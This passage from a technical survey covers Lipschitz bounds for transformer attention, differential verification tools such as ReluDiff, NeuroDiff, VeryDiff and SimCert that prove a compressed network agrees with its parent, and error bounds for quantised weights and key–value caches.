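The bounds above depend only on the weights, the number of tokens and the size of the vectors. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, include the attention pattern at the actual input. For an input matrix X and attention weights P, the local constant at X satisfies:

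- L ≤ ‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖² ‖A‖ m)

m is softmax's largest local constant at any position. The constant at a position is at most p_1(1 − p_1 + p_2), where p_1 and p_2 are the two highest weights there. For the weights 0.73, 0.21 and 0.06 from the maximum-finding model, this bound is 0.35, and the exact value is 0.34. The constant reaches ½ only when two keys share all the attention equally. Attention is least sensitive when it is concentrated on one key or spread evenly over many. The constant is 0.03 for weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and 0.01 when 100 keys get equal weight.

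On ViT-L, a large vision transformer, the formula for softmax was off by 3.5% on average, compared with 85% for an earlier formula, 2p_1(1 − p_1). The resulting bound on attention was also well below Castin and colleagues' bound across the model's heads and layers. But it applies to a single input, like the slope at x = 1 in the example above. A certificate would also need to bound how the attention pattern changes for nearby inputs.

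Yudin and colleagues tested robustness with attacks and did not compute certified accuracy. They trained a vision transformer with a penalty on m and attacked it with pixel changes of up to 4/255. On the image dataset CIFAR-100, accuracy under a four-step attack rose from 13.1% to 18.9%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 91.05% to 88.83%.

*Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* (Havens, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) presents LoFAST, a method that bounds how far the output can move from its original value when the input moves anywhere within a ball of radius ε. This bound is weaker than a local Lipschitz constant, which must cover every pair of points in the ball, but it is enough for a certificate.

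LoFAST splits the change in a head's output into two parts. The first applies the original attention pattern to the change in the input vectors. This operation is linear, so its largest singular value gives the exact worst case. The second is the change in the attention pattern multiplied by the new values, which LoFAST bounds using the largest possible change in the scores. LoFAST uses a softmax constant of 1, and the correct value of ½ would halve this bound. In the heads Havens and colleagues examined, the first part dominated when the perturbation was small and the input vectors were short.

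They passed these bounds from layer to layer and certified an image if its margin exceeded √2 times the final bound. The table compares their certified accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with that of α,β-CROWN. Distances are Euclidean and measured over the whole image, so changing one colour value by about 13 of its 255 levels gives a distance of 0.05.

| Layers | Method | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | Seconds per image |
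|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | α,β-CROWN | 41.2% | 14.1% | failed | 6.7 |
| 3 | LoFAST | 29.1% | 16.0% | 3.0% | 0.055 |
| 4 | α,β-CROWN | 42.9% | failed | failed | 13.3 |
| 4 | LoFAST | 28.9% | 11.9% | 0.8% | 0.077 |
| 5 | α,β-CROWN | 44.7% | failed | failed | 20.4 |
| 5 | LoFAST | 27.6% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.094 |

The failures came from numerical overflow, and α,β-CROWN ran out of memory at six layers. LoFAST was more than 100 times faster, but its bounds were looser at the smallest distance. The two methods certified partly different sets of images. Running LoFAST first and then α,β-CROWN on the remaining images therefore raised certified accuracy for a three-layer model at ε = 0.05 from 14.35% to 20.03%.

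These models use standard attention, but Havens and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with an operation that shortens any vector longer than a set length, gave the feedforward layers a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and limited the norms of the attention matrices. Without such limits, the bounds would grow much faster with depth.

### Multiplying constants across layers

If one layer has a constant of 2 and the next has a constant of 3, the two together have a constant of at most 6. This product is always a sound bound, but it can be too large, because the change one layer magnifies most may not produce the change the next layer magnifies most. Suppose one layer doubles x_1 and halves x_2, and the next halves x_1 and doubles x_2. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. For ten such pairs in a row, the product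 is 1,048,576, while the true constant is still 1.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to keep the product small by design. A residual connection, x + block(x), can double the bound even if the block's constant is 1. They replaced it with a weighted average of x and the block's output, which keeps the bound at 1 in that case. They also removed LayerNorm, divided attention scores by d_k instead of √d_k, and capped the norms of the weight matrices after every training step. They measured a change by its largest root-mean-square size at any position.

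A model with 2 million parameters reached 60% accuracy at predicting Shakespeare text with a bound below 2. Its loss was lower than that of a larger published baseline, although that baseline may not have been carefully tuned. On internet text, models with 145 million parameters gave these results:

| Cap on matrix norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
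| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (baseline) | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model that matched the baseline also trained on four times as much text. Its bound is 10²⁶⁴, so a margin of 10 would certify a radius of less than 10⁻²⁶³, which is too small to be useful.

A simplified calculation shows how such numbers arise. A block with two matrices of norm 16 can lengthen a vector by a factor of up to 256. In a 12-layer model with 24 residual connections, the block's output gets a weight of 1/24 and its input x gets 23/24, so each step can multiply the length by up to (23 + 256)/24, or about 11.6. After 24 steps, the worst case is nearly 4 × 10²⁵. Attention adds further growth because its Lipschitz constant depends on the size of its input vectors, so the worst-case sensitivity bound at every layer also depends on a worst-case bound on their size.

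The bound is an upper limit, and the model may be far less sensitive. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was 160, far below what the worst-case calculation allows. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the worst case and that tighter methods could lower the bound. But small activations on one batch do not prove that the model is insensitive, and its true constant remains unknown.

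### Designs since 2025

As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz versions of attention better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

The most successful Lipschitz designs for images avoid attention. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann) builds on a vision transformer that moves information between image patches by shifting it. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales a related approach to billions of parameters and reports better ordinary and certified accuracy than earlier methods on four image datasets, including ImageNet. It combines shifts, which only rearrange numbers, with matrices that preserve length. Each of these operations has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so the product of their constants stays at 1 at any depth.

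*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) uses a form of attention with its sign reversed. In slides on this work, Furuya defines the new layer as x minus a step size η times a softmax-weighted average of vectors Ay, where y runs over the context and each score is x · Ay. The layer's derivative with respect to x is the identity minus η times the covariance of those vectors. In ordinary attention this covariance can increase sensitivity without limit, but here subtracting it counteracts the change in x. If η is at most 2 divided by the largest squared length among the vectors Ay, the layer cannot magnify a change in x.

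That guarantee holds for a fixed context. In self-attention, every token is also part of other tokens' context, so a certificate for the whole layer needs a further bound on how a change in the context affects the output.

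## Proving that two networks agree

A Lipschitz constant limits how far one model's output moves when its input changes. But when a verifier compares a parent with its compressed model, both receive the same input and only the weights differ. For small feedforward ReLU networks, several tools can prove agreement in this setting by tracking the difference between the two networks from layer to layer.

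### Definitions of agreement

Let f be the parent model and g the compressed model. They are ε-equivalent if their outputs stay within ε of each other across the whole domain, and top-1 equivalent if they give the same highest-ranked answer across the whole domain. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) introduced a narrower version of top-1 equivalence, called δ-top-1 equivalence, which requires the same answer only where f gives its answer a softmax probability of at least δ, with δ between ½ and 1. The paper calls that probability the model's confidence.

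A simple rule connects ε-equivalence to the model's answers. Suppose the two models are ε-equivalent and the parent ranks answer k first with a margin above 2ε. For any other answer j, the compressed model's logit g_k is at least f_k − ε, and g_j is at most f_j + ε. Therefore:

- g_k − g_j ≥ (f_k − f_j) − 2ε > 0

If compression changes each logit by at most ε, and the parent model ranks output k first by a margin of more than 2ε, the compressed model also ranks k first. A margin of exactly 2ε is not enough. If the parent's logits are 2.00 and 1.98 and ε is 0.01, both of the compressed model's logits could be 1.99. The bound must cover every output, since a bound on the winning logit alone would let another logit rise by any amount.

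Confidence guarantees a margin too. If answer k has a probability of at least δ, all the other answers together have at most 1 − δ. The exponential of any other logit is therefore at most (1 − δ)/δ times that of f_k, and taking logarithms gives:

- margin ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ))

For δ = 0.9 this is about 2.20, so proving ε-equivalence with ε below 1.09 also proves that the two networks agree wherever the parent is at least 90% confident.

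### Ties, shifts and wrong parents

The same two models can agree under one definition and disagree under another. The table applies each definition at a single input with two possible answers, A and B. In the last two rows, B is correct.

| Case | Parent's logits (A, B) | Compressed model's logits | Within ε = 0.1 | Same answer | δ-top-1, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent nearly tied | 2.00, 1.99 | 1.99, 2.00 | Yes | No | Holds |
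| Both logits raised by 5 | 4, 1 | 9, 6 | No | Yes | Holds |
| Parent confident but wrong | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | No | No | Fails |
| Parent unsure and wrong | 1.5, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.5 | No | No | Holds |

Near-ties make top-1 equivalence very hard to satisfy on a large domain. Where the parent's answer changes from A to B, its top logits are tied, and the compressed model must switch at exactly the same inputs to be equivalent. Almost any change to the weights moves this boundary slightly, so Teuber and colleagues consider top-1 equivalence typically impossible to prove over large parts of the input space. The confidence threshold excludes inputs near the boundary from the domain.

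None of the definitions gives a compressed model credit for correcting its parent's errors. If a definition uses a confidence threshold, the compressed model may correct errors where the parent's confidence is below the threshold, but it must repeat the rest. A very high threshold also limits what a proof can show. If the parent is almost never 99.99999% confident, proving agreement at that level shows little about the compressed model.

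*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* proposes a weaker condition for a single network, which must give two nearby inputs the same answer only if it is confident in both answers. Applied to two models, this condition would also allow them to disagree when the compressed model is unsure, which makes sense if a person reviews the unsure cases.

Proving that two networks agree is as hard in the worst case as verifying one network. Teuber and colleagues proved that top-1 equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete. Earlier work had shown the same for ε-equivalence.

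### Why separate bounds fail

Suppose the parent computes ReLU(x) and the compressed model computes ReLU(0.9x), for x between −1 and 1. The difference between their outputs is 0 when x is negative and 0.1x when x is positive, so it ranges from 0 to 0.1. Bounding each output separately gives [0, 1] for the parent and [0, 0.9] for the compressed model, and subtracting these intervals gives a range of −0.9 to 1. The lower end comes from subtracting the compressed model's output at x = 1 from the parent's output at x = 0.

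A verifier can instead join the two models into one network that takes a single input x and returns the difference between their outputs. This helps only partly. Linear bounds with a lower slope of ½ give a range of −0.5 to 0.55, and so do zonotopes. The zonotope gives each ReLU its own error coefficient, so the two errors can't cancel even though they come from nearly the same function.

Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) showed how serious this problem is by joining a network to an identical copy of itself. The verifier ReluVal could not prove within several hours that the two outputs were equal, and DeepPoly, which does not refine its bounds, could not prove it at all. The paper's own tool, ReluDiff, proved it in less than a second.

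### Tracking the difference

Differential verification computes bounds on three things at each layer: the parent's values, the compressed model's values and the difference between them. At the input the difference is 0. Let h and h̃ be the two models' values before a linear layer, with weights W in the parent and W̃ in the compressed model. The difference after the layer is:

- Wh − W̃h̃ = W(h − h̃) + (W − W̃)h̃

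The term W(h − h̃) carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and (W − W̃)h̃ adds the difference that compression introduced in this layer. Any difference in the biases adds to these two terms.

Suppose compression changes a weight from 2 to 1.9. The value it multiplies is between 1 and 3 in the compressed model, and the parent's value differs from that by at most 0.1. The formula bounds the difference between the two products (parent minus compressed) between −0.1 and 0.5. Bounding each product separately gives 1.8 to 6.2 for the parent and 1.9 to 5.7 for the compressed model, which allows a difference from −3.9 to 4.3.

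At a ReLU, each of the two matching neurons can be always on, always off or undecided, which makes nine cases. If both are on, the difference between their values passes through unchanged, and if both are off, it becomes 0. The undecided cases need approximation, but a ReLU never enlarges the difference. In the example with 0.9x, the inputs to the two ReLUs differ by 0.1x, so the outputs differ by at most 0.1 in either direction. This range is about a fifth as wide as the one from linear bounds on the joined network.

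If the bound on the difference is still too large, ReluDiff splits the domain. It splits the input with the largest product of its range and the difference between the two networks' gradients. Splitting the example at x = 0 gives the exact answer, because each neuron is then either on or off throughout each half. This split would not help if we computed separate intervals for the two networks, because the bound on the half where x is positive would still be −0.9 to 1.

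### ReluDiff and NeuroDiff

Paulsen and colleagues compressed 49 networks by cutting their weights from 32 to 16 bits. Of these, 45 were ACAS Xu networks, which advise pilots how to avoid collisions and have six layers of 50 neurons. The others classified handwritten digits or human movements, and the largest had four layers of 1,024 neurons. Their tool, ReluDiff, proved 745 of 842 properties, while no other tool proved more than 413. On the largest network, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 properties when each pixel could change by up to 3 of 255 brightness levels.

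In the same year, *NEURODIFF* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) replaced ReluDiff's fixed bounds at undecided neurons with sloping ones. In the ReLU example, NeuroDiff bounds the difference below by 0.05x − 0.05 and above by 0.05x + 0.05. The overall range is still −0.1 to 0.1, but the band is half as wide at each x, and later layers can use the bounds' dependence on x to cancel terms. NeuroDiff also introduces new variables for the differences at some early undecided neurons, so that errors from the same neuron can cancel later.

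A small network from the paper, with weights rounded to whole numbers, shows the effect of each step:

| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Separate linear bounds | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| Sloping bounds | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| Sloping bounds and new variables | −1.65 to 1.18 |

On the ACAS Xu networks with ε = 0.01 (1% of the output range), NeuroDiff proved 138 properties and an improved ReluDiff proved 91. On the largest digit network, with 27 pixels free to take any value, NeuroDiff proved 83 of 100 properties and ReluDiff proved none.

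Both tools bound the difference for only one output, usually the predicted answer, so the margin rule does not apply and the proofs do not establish that the models give the same answers. The tools also ignore runtime rounding errors, so the proofs may not hold for the 16-bit networks that would actually run. Teuber and colleagues point this out and left these benchmarks out of their own tests for that reason.

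Many quantised networks also round their intermediate values. Two nearly equal numbers can then round to values a full step apart, which the rules for ReLU don't cover. QEBVerif, a 2023 tool, is designed for quantised networks. Teuber and colleagues describe it as sound and complete, but not directly applicable to other kinds of network.

### Differential zonotopes

Teuber and colleagues applied the idea to zonotopes in a tool called VeryDiff. It computes one zonotope for each model and one for the difference, and all three share coefficients. The rule for the difference adds no new error in six of the nine ReLU cases and one new coefficient in the other three. For the ReLU example, the result is 0.05x + 0.05e, with e between −1 and 1, the same band as NeuroDiff's.

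To check ε-equivalence, VeryDiff computes the largest possible difference from the difference zonotope. To check top-1 equivalence, it solves a linear program for each pair of answers k and j to find how far the compressed model can rank j above k while the parent ranks k first. The confidence version also requires the parent to favor k by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). With more than two answers, this condition includes some inputs on which the parent's confidence is below δ. For example, at δ = 0.9 the required lead is 2.20, but in a network with five answers, that lead is compatible with a confidence of only 69%. VeryDiff may therefore report a counterexample that does not meet the confidence threshold, although its proofs remain sound.

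The researchers ran VeryDiff with and without the difference zonotope. The pruned networks classified handwritten digits, particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider or grains of rice.

| Property | Networks | Questions | Proved with difference zonotope | Proved without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-equivalence | ACAS Xu, 5–30% of neurons pruned | 306 | 150 | 149 |
| ε-equivalence | Digits, 5% of neurons pruned | 701 | 352 | 23 |
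| ε-equivalence | Digits, 21% or 51% of weights pruned, retrained | 3,200 | 484 | 106 |
| Top-1 | Digits, 5% of neurons pruned | 1,199 | 885 | 895 |
| Top-1 | Digits, 21% or 51% of weights pruned, retrained | 2,400 | 1,401 | 1,433 |
| δ-top-1 | Particle jets, 10–50% of neurons pruned, retrained | 1,600 | 77 | 73 |
| δ-top-1 | Rice, 10–50% of neurons pruned | 640 | 236 | 200 |
| δ-top-1 | Rice, 10–90% of neurons pruned, retrained | 1,152 | 347 | 339 |

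Tracking the difference greatly helped with ε-equivalence on the digit networks but slightly hurt with top-1 equivalence. To see why, suppose there are only two answers and the verifier has proved that compression lowers the parent's lead by at most 0.6. Top-1 equivalence assumes only that the parent's lead is at least 0, so the compressed model's lead could be as low as −0.6, and the bound doesn't prove that the two models agree. If the parent is at least 90% confident, its lead is at least 2.20, so the compressed model's lead is at least 1.60 and the models agree.

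The benefit of the difference zonotope therefore depends on the threshold. As δ approaches ½, the required lead falls to 0 and the problem becomes ordinary top-1 equivalence. As δ approaches 1, few inputs remain and the proof becomes easier with either method. At δ = 0.99, the difference zonotope made proofs for the particle networks up to 677 times faster. Even where it adds few proofs, it can allow agreement to be proved at a lower threshold. For one particle network with two layers of 20 neurons, VeryDiff proved agreement at 90% confidence in five minutes. Without the difference zonotope, it covered only 19% of the domain in ten minutes.

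VeryDiff also proved agreement in more cases than the general verifier α,β-CROWN, which received the two networks joined together. The counts were 77 against 18 for the particle networks and 352 against 175 for the lightly pruned digit network. However, α,β-CROWN was better at finding counterexamples on the digit network, probably because it runs attacks first.

The particle results also show that accuracy is a poor guide to agreement. VeryDiff found counterexamples to 1,427 of the 1,600 questions, leaving 173 without one. Of the 40 compressed networks, 22 stayed within one percentage point of the parent's accuracy. These 22 networks account for 880 questions, so at least 707 of those questions, or 80%, had a counterexample. However, the domains were boxes around the average input and may contain combinations of values that no real particle jet produces.

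The method works best when the two sets of weights are close. Its advantage shrank with heavier pruning, with retraining and in networks with four hidden layers instead of two. Distillation is harder because the two models may have no matching neurons. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2024) instead join the two networks in *Compression Repair for Feedforward Neural Networks Based on Model Equivalence Evaluation*. If one network is shallower, they add layers to it that pass values on unchanged. They then compute the set of possible output differences and retrain the compressed model until that set is small enough. Their method splits the set at undecided ReLUs, so the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

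### SimCert

A proof of ε-equivalence fails if a single input in the domain violates the bound. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes this requirement: the two networks' outputs must differ by at most ε on at least a share γ of the domain, measured by volume. If γ is 99.99%, the difference may exceed ε on up to 0.01% of the domain.

When pruning removes a neuron, SimCert replaces it with a dummy neuron that outputs 0, so that the layers still match. If the parent's neuron outputs a value between 0 and 0.3, the difference also lies between 0 and 0.3. The remaining weights are unchanged, so the difference passes through the parent's weights with no new term. Paulsen and Wang had already noted that NeuroDiff can handle a removed neuron by setting its incoming weights to 0, and the SimCert experiments use NeuroDiff to compute worst-case results for pruned networks. Li and colleagues nevertheless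 present their handling of removed neurons as an extension that earlier differential verifiers lacked.

SimCert's probability is over inputs drawn at random from the domain, with each coordinate independent of the others. The tool computes linear bounds on the difference that hold at every input, then bounds the share of inputs at which those linear bounds exceed ε, without running the model on sampled inputs. For the second step, an earlier framework, PROVEN, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the range of each input. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also depends on the variance and often gives a tighter bound when the difference varies little.

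In an example from the paper, x is uniform between −1 and 1, the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and ε is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the difference stays within ±ε for at least 13.9% of inputs, and Bernstein's guarantees 23.6%. The linear bounds imply at least 77.8%, because the upper one never exceeds 0.43 and the lower one falls below −0.5 only when x is below −0.56. This direct calculation is harder with many input variables, but the example shows that applying either inequality can lose a lot of precision.

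The largest test used an image classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons. For each image, 30 random pixels could change, and the tools searched for the largest change they could certify. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Neurons pruned | ε | All inputs (NeuroDiff) | 99.99% of inputs (PROVEN) | 99.99% of inputs (SimCert) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
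| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

Giving up the guarantee on 0.01% of the region increased the certified radius by 9% to 20%. The rows are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues allowed a larger ε for heavier pruning.

This is a modest gain for a weaker guarantee. Real images occupy a tiny part of the region, and neighbouring pixels are not independent, so the inputs that matter could all fall in the excluded 0.01%. The definition also applies to each output separately. If each of ten outputs meets the bound on 99.99% of the region, all ten are guaranteed to meet it together on only 99.9%, and the margin rule requires all ten to meet it.

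### What attention would require

None of these tools handles attention. Li and colleagues name transformers and distillation as future work. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, which extends VeryDiff's method to pairs of inputs, also covers only feedforward ReLU networks, with up to 500 ReLUs. A verifier that supports attention could in principle check two joined transformers, but it would lose the same cancellations as in the ReLU example.

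A differential verifier for transformers could handle the linear maps and residual sums with the existing rules. It would need new ones for the other operations. For the query–key product, let q and k be the parent's query and key, and q̃ and k̃ the compressed model's. The same rearrangement as for a linear layer gives:

- q·k − q̃·k̃ = (q − q̃)·k + q̃·(k − k̃)

Each term still multiplies two changing quantities, but one of them is now small. The largest gap between the planes that bound a product is the width of one quantity's range times the width of the other's. If each entry of the queries and keys has a range of width 2, and each difference has a range of width 0.02, the largest gap is 0.04 for each product in the formula. Bounding the original products separately gives a largest gap of 4 for each product in each model.

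For softmax, the half-range bound already limits the total change in the attention weights to the largest change in any score. To get from there to the head's output, the verifier can split the difference again, with a_j and v_j for the parent's weights and values:

- Σ a_j v_j − Σ ã_j ṽ_j = Σ (a_j − ã_j) v_j + Σ ã_j (v_j − ṽ_j)

The changes in the attention weights add up to 0, so the first sum is the effect of moving attention from some value vectors to others. If the sizes of these changes, ignoring sign, add up to at most 0.1, then at most 0.05 of the attention moves. With value vectors at most 4 apart, this shifts the output by at most 0.2. If each value vector also changes by at most 0.05, the outputs differ by at most 0.25 in total.

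These are fixed bounds, like ReluDiff's. NeuroDiff's results suggest that sloping bounds, which track how the difference depends on the input, would be much tighter after several layers. For softmax, sloping bounds would require linear functions of the scores and their differences that provably lie above and below the change in each weight.

A removed head, like a removed neuron, can be treated as one that stays in place but adds 0 to the residual stream. The difference is then the parent head's whole output. Because the attention weights are positive and sum to one, this output is never longer than the longest value vector after multiplication by the output matrix. If the developers replace the head with a constant vector instead of 0, the difference is at most the largest distance from that constant to any of these multiplied vectors. This bound can be much smaller than the bound for 0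 when the head's output is nearly the same on every input.

The MLP and LayerNorm also need their own rules. GELU, the smooth activation function in GPT-2, can enlarge a difference by up to 13%, whereas ReLU never enlarges one. LayerNorm can make a small difference between the models very large if either model's divisor can come close to zero.

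## Error bounds for quantised and pruned transformer layers

Researchers have proved error bounds for several parts of a transformer, but no differential verifier handles a whole transformer yet. Most of these bounds are for quantisation, which changes every weight slightly.

### Rounding one weight matrix

Each output of a linear layer is a weighted sum x · w of N inputs. Rounding to the nearest value on a grid with spacing δ moves each weight by at most δ/2. The rounded weights q therefore differ from w by a vector of length at most √N δ/2, and for every input x:

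- |x · w − x · q| ≤ |x| × √N × δ/2

With 768 weights, a spacing of 0.01 and inputs of Euclidean length up to 10, rounding changes the output by at most 1.39. Anyone who has both the original weights w and the rounded weights q can tighten this bound by using the actual length of w − q. The resulting bound, |x| × |w − q|, is the exact worst case for inputs of length |x|, because an input that points in the direction of w − q reaches it.

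The spacing between grid values depends on the largest weight. *OptRot* (Gadhikar, Grazzi and Hensman, 2025) bounds the error of rounding to nearest in terms of this weight and the number of bits b. The 2^b grid values have to cover the whole range of the weights, so the largest rounding error is the largest weight divided by 2^b − 1. With four bits and weights between −0.3 and 0.3, this is 0.02. A single weight of 3 raises it to 0.2, and every weight between −0.3 and 0.3 then becomes either −0.2 or 0.2. OptRot reduces such outliers by rotating the weight matrices in ways that cancel out across the network, so the rotations alone don't change the function the model computes.

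### Correcting errors with OPTQ

OPTQ, also known as GPTQ, is a standard method for quantising language models. It rounds the weights one at a time, and after each step it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to minimise the squared error on calibration data. These data are the layer's inputs while the model processes sample text.

Suppose a layer has two weights of 0.4, the grid consists of whole numbers, and the two inputs are always equal in the calibration data. Rounding to nearest turns both weights into 0. OPTQ rounds the first weight to 0, raises the second to 0.8 to compensate, and then rounds it to 1.

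| Input | Original output | Rounding to nearest | OPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), as in the calibration data | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1), unlike the calibration data | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Compared with rounding to nearest, OPTQ reduces the error on the first input from 0.8 to 0.2 but increases the error on the second from 0 to 1.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Post-Training Quantization*, proved what they describe as the first quantitative error bounds for OPTQ. They start from an exact formula. Let X be the matrix of calibration data, with one row for each recorded input vector, so that column j holds the values of input j. Then:

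- squared calibration error = Σ_j (rounding error of weight j)² × (length of the part of column j that later columns cannot reproduce)²

In the example, the second column reproduces the first completely, so the first weight's rounding error contributes nothing. The formula also suggests that developers usually process the longest columns first because many later columns can then compensate for them, whereas no columns remain to compensate for the last one.

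In practice, OPTQ also penalises large adjustments, with a strength λ. As λ grows, the adjustments shrink and OPTQ turns into rounding to nearest. The worst-case bounds on the error over the whole calibration set are:

- rounding to nearest: √N × δ/2 × ‖X‖
- OPTQ: √N × δ/2 × √(average squared column length + λ), or the bound for rounding to nearest if that is smaller

The spectral norm ‖X‖ is at least as large as the root-mean-square column length, and much larger when the inputs are strongly correlated. If 4,096 inputs are always equal and λ is small, OPTQ's bound is 64 times smaller. The bounds are equal when the columns are equally long and perpendicular to one another.

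The same analysis also bounds OPTQ's error on other inputs. When λ is 1% of the average squared column length, a common choice, the proved limit on the length of w − q is about ten times the limit for rounding to nearest, so the guarantee for arbitrary inputs is about ten times weaker. The actual length may be much smaller and is easy to compute.

These bounds assume an infinite quantisation grid. Gadhikar and colleagues point out that on a finite grid, the adjustments can push a weight far outside the available range, and forcing it back can cause a large error. Zhang and colleagues constructed cases in which a weight overshoots the original range by an amount proportional to √N × δ, and cases in which a single output has an error of that order. A bound on the total error does not rule out such an error in a single output, and one badly wrong logit is enough to change the model's answer.

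A variant that rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct, has better worst-case guarantees. With high probability, the overshoot grows only with √(log N), and each output has its own error bound. If the error bound for every logit is less than half the parent model's margin, the answer can't change.

### Inputs outside the calibration data

George and Saab (2026), in *Generalization Behavior of OPTQ and the Role of Regularization*, bound the average squared error on new inputs. Their first result assumes that the m calibration inputs and the new input come independently from one distribution and have length at most R. If λ = 8R² ln(N/ε), then with probability at least 1 − ε:

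- average squared error on a new input ≤ 2 × (mean squared calibration error + λ|w − q|²/m)

The penalty is essential because without it, w − q could be large in a direction that the calibration data miss, such as (1, −1) in the example.

A larger λ lowers the factor of 2 towards 1. The theorem gives a bound only if λ exceeds 2R² ln(N/ε). For N = 4,096 and ε = 0.01, the usual choice of λ can meet this condition only with more than 10 million calibration inputs. Tokens from the same text are also not independent, so the theorem does not directly cover ordinary use of OPTQ.

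The second result, for the randomised variant, holds for any distribution of new inputs, however different from the calibration data. If λ is at least the largest squared column length, the expected squared error is at most δ²/2 times the mean squared length of the new inputs. This bound is within a constant factor of the typical error from rounding to nearest.

George and Saab use these results to derive a new formula for λ. When there are as many calibration inputs as weights, it gives a value 100 times the usual one. In simulations with 64 inputs, the new value greatly reduced the error when calibration data were scarce and did about as well as the usual one when data were plentiful. They did not test the formula on a language model. Both results bound an average error, so the error on a particular input can still be large.

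### Quantised keys and values

While generating text, a language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key–value cache. For LLaMA 3.1-8B, a cache of 128,000 tokens takes up about 17 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, so developers often quantise the cache.

Rounding a key changes its score for a query q by at most Σ |q_c| σ_c / (2√d_k), where σ_c is the grid spacing for entry c of the keys. With 64 entries, each query entry equal to 1 and a spacing of 0.0125, the bound is 0.05.

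Suppose no score moves by more than d. The changes then span a range of at most 2d, so the half-range bound on softmax limits the total change in the attention weights to d. As before, at most half of that total, d/2, moves between tokens, and rounding the values adds at most the largest error in any value vector. Altogether:

- output error ≤ d/2 × (largest distance between two value vectors) + largest value error

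With d = 0.05 and values at most 4 apart, the keys contribute at most 0.1 to the error. If rounding also moves each value by up to 0.02, the total error is at most 0.12. The bound does not depend on the number of tokens.

Calver (2026), in *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention*, describes a system that computes a bound of this kind while the model runs, for every head and every new token. It keeps 8-bit keys and 4-bit values in the graphics processor's memory and the 16-bit originals in ordinary memory. It first estimates the attention pattern from the 8-bit keys, in blocks of 16 tokens. Then it fetches the original keys for the most-attended blocks, aiming to cover 99.5% of the estimated attention. The bound has two terms:

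- keys: 2V × e^(2d) × t × (e^(2d) − 1)
- values: Σ_b (attention on block b) × (largest value error in block b)

V is the length of the longest value vector, and t is the estimated share of attention on blocks that still use 8-bit keys. The factor e^(2d) allows for errors in that estimate. Calver gives 0.18 as a typical value of d for LLaMA 3.1-8B. With t = 0.005, the key term is about 0.006V. If every key stayed at 8 bits, the simpler bound above would give 0.18V, so fetching a few precise keys makes the guarantee about 30 times tighter.

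The system has four ways to increase precision:

1. It fetches original keys for more blocks.
2. It fetches original values for blocks whose estimated contribution to the value error exceeds 0.05.
3. It recomputes a head at 16 bits if the 8-bit and 16-bit keys disagree about the most-attended block, or if an unfetched block might rank first.
4. It recomputes the whole layer at 16 bits.

With 64,000 tokens, it used the first two at nearly every step. It recomputed single heads in 1.2% of cases on books and 2.2% on a retrieval test, and never had to recompute a whole layer.

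A disagreement about ranking triggers the third measure, so a large bound alone does not guarantee a recomputation. The largest key term in the tests was 18.1. Calver infers that heads with such large bounds fell back to 16 bits, but the system did not log the bounds for the outputs it returned.

The table compares the system with an ordinary 16-bit cache and with a version that uses the same quantisation but no checks or fetching. The retrieval test uses a long text with ten facts hidden in it. RULER is a set of retrieval, variable-tracking and word-extraction tasks.

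| Tokens | Retrieval, 16-bit | Retrieval, unchecked | Retrieval, checked | RULER, 16-bit | RULER, checked | Time per token | Cache memory on the processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 39% | 8% | 39% | 90.8% | 83.9% | 2.7× | 4.57× |
| 32,000 | 51% | 10% | 49% | 87.8% | 86.0% | 3.8× | 1.57× |
| 64,000 | 66% | 5% | 66% | 88.5% | 90.1% | 4.1× | 1.07× |
| 128,000 | – | – | – | 77.9% | 78.3% | 4.8× | 0.82× |

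The last two columns are relative to the 16-bit cache. At 128,000 tokens, the model failed the retrieval test even with 16 bits. The checks recover nearly all the accuracy that plain quantisation loses, but they make the model several times slower. At this setting the system saves memory only on the longest inputs, because it needs a fixed amount of space for the keys and values it fetches.

The loss of 6.9 percentage points on RULER at 8,000 tokens occurred even though every step had a valid error bound. Restoring 16-bit values reduced the loss to 0.4 points, so the 4-bit values were the main cause, although their error bound for a single head was typically only about 0.02. Calver attributes the loss to these small errors accumulating over 32 layers and many generated tokens until they change some answers.

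### Heads with zeroed weights

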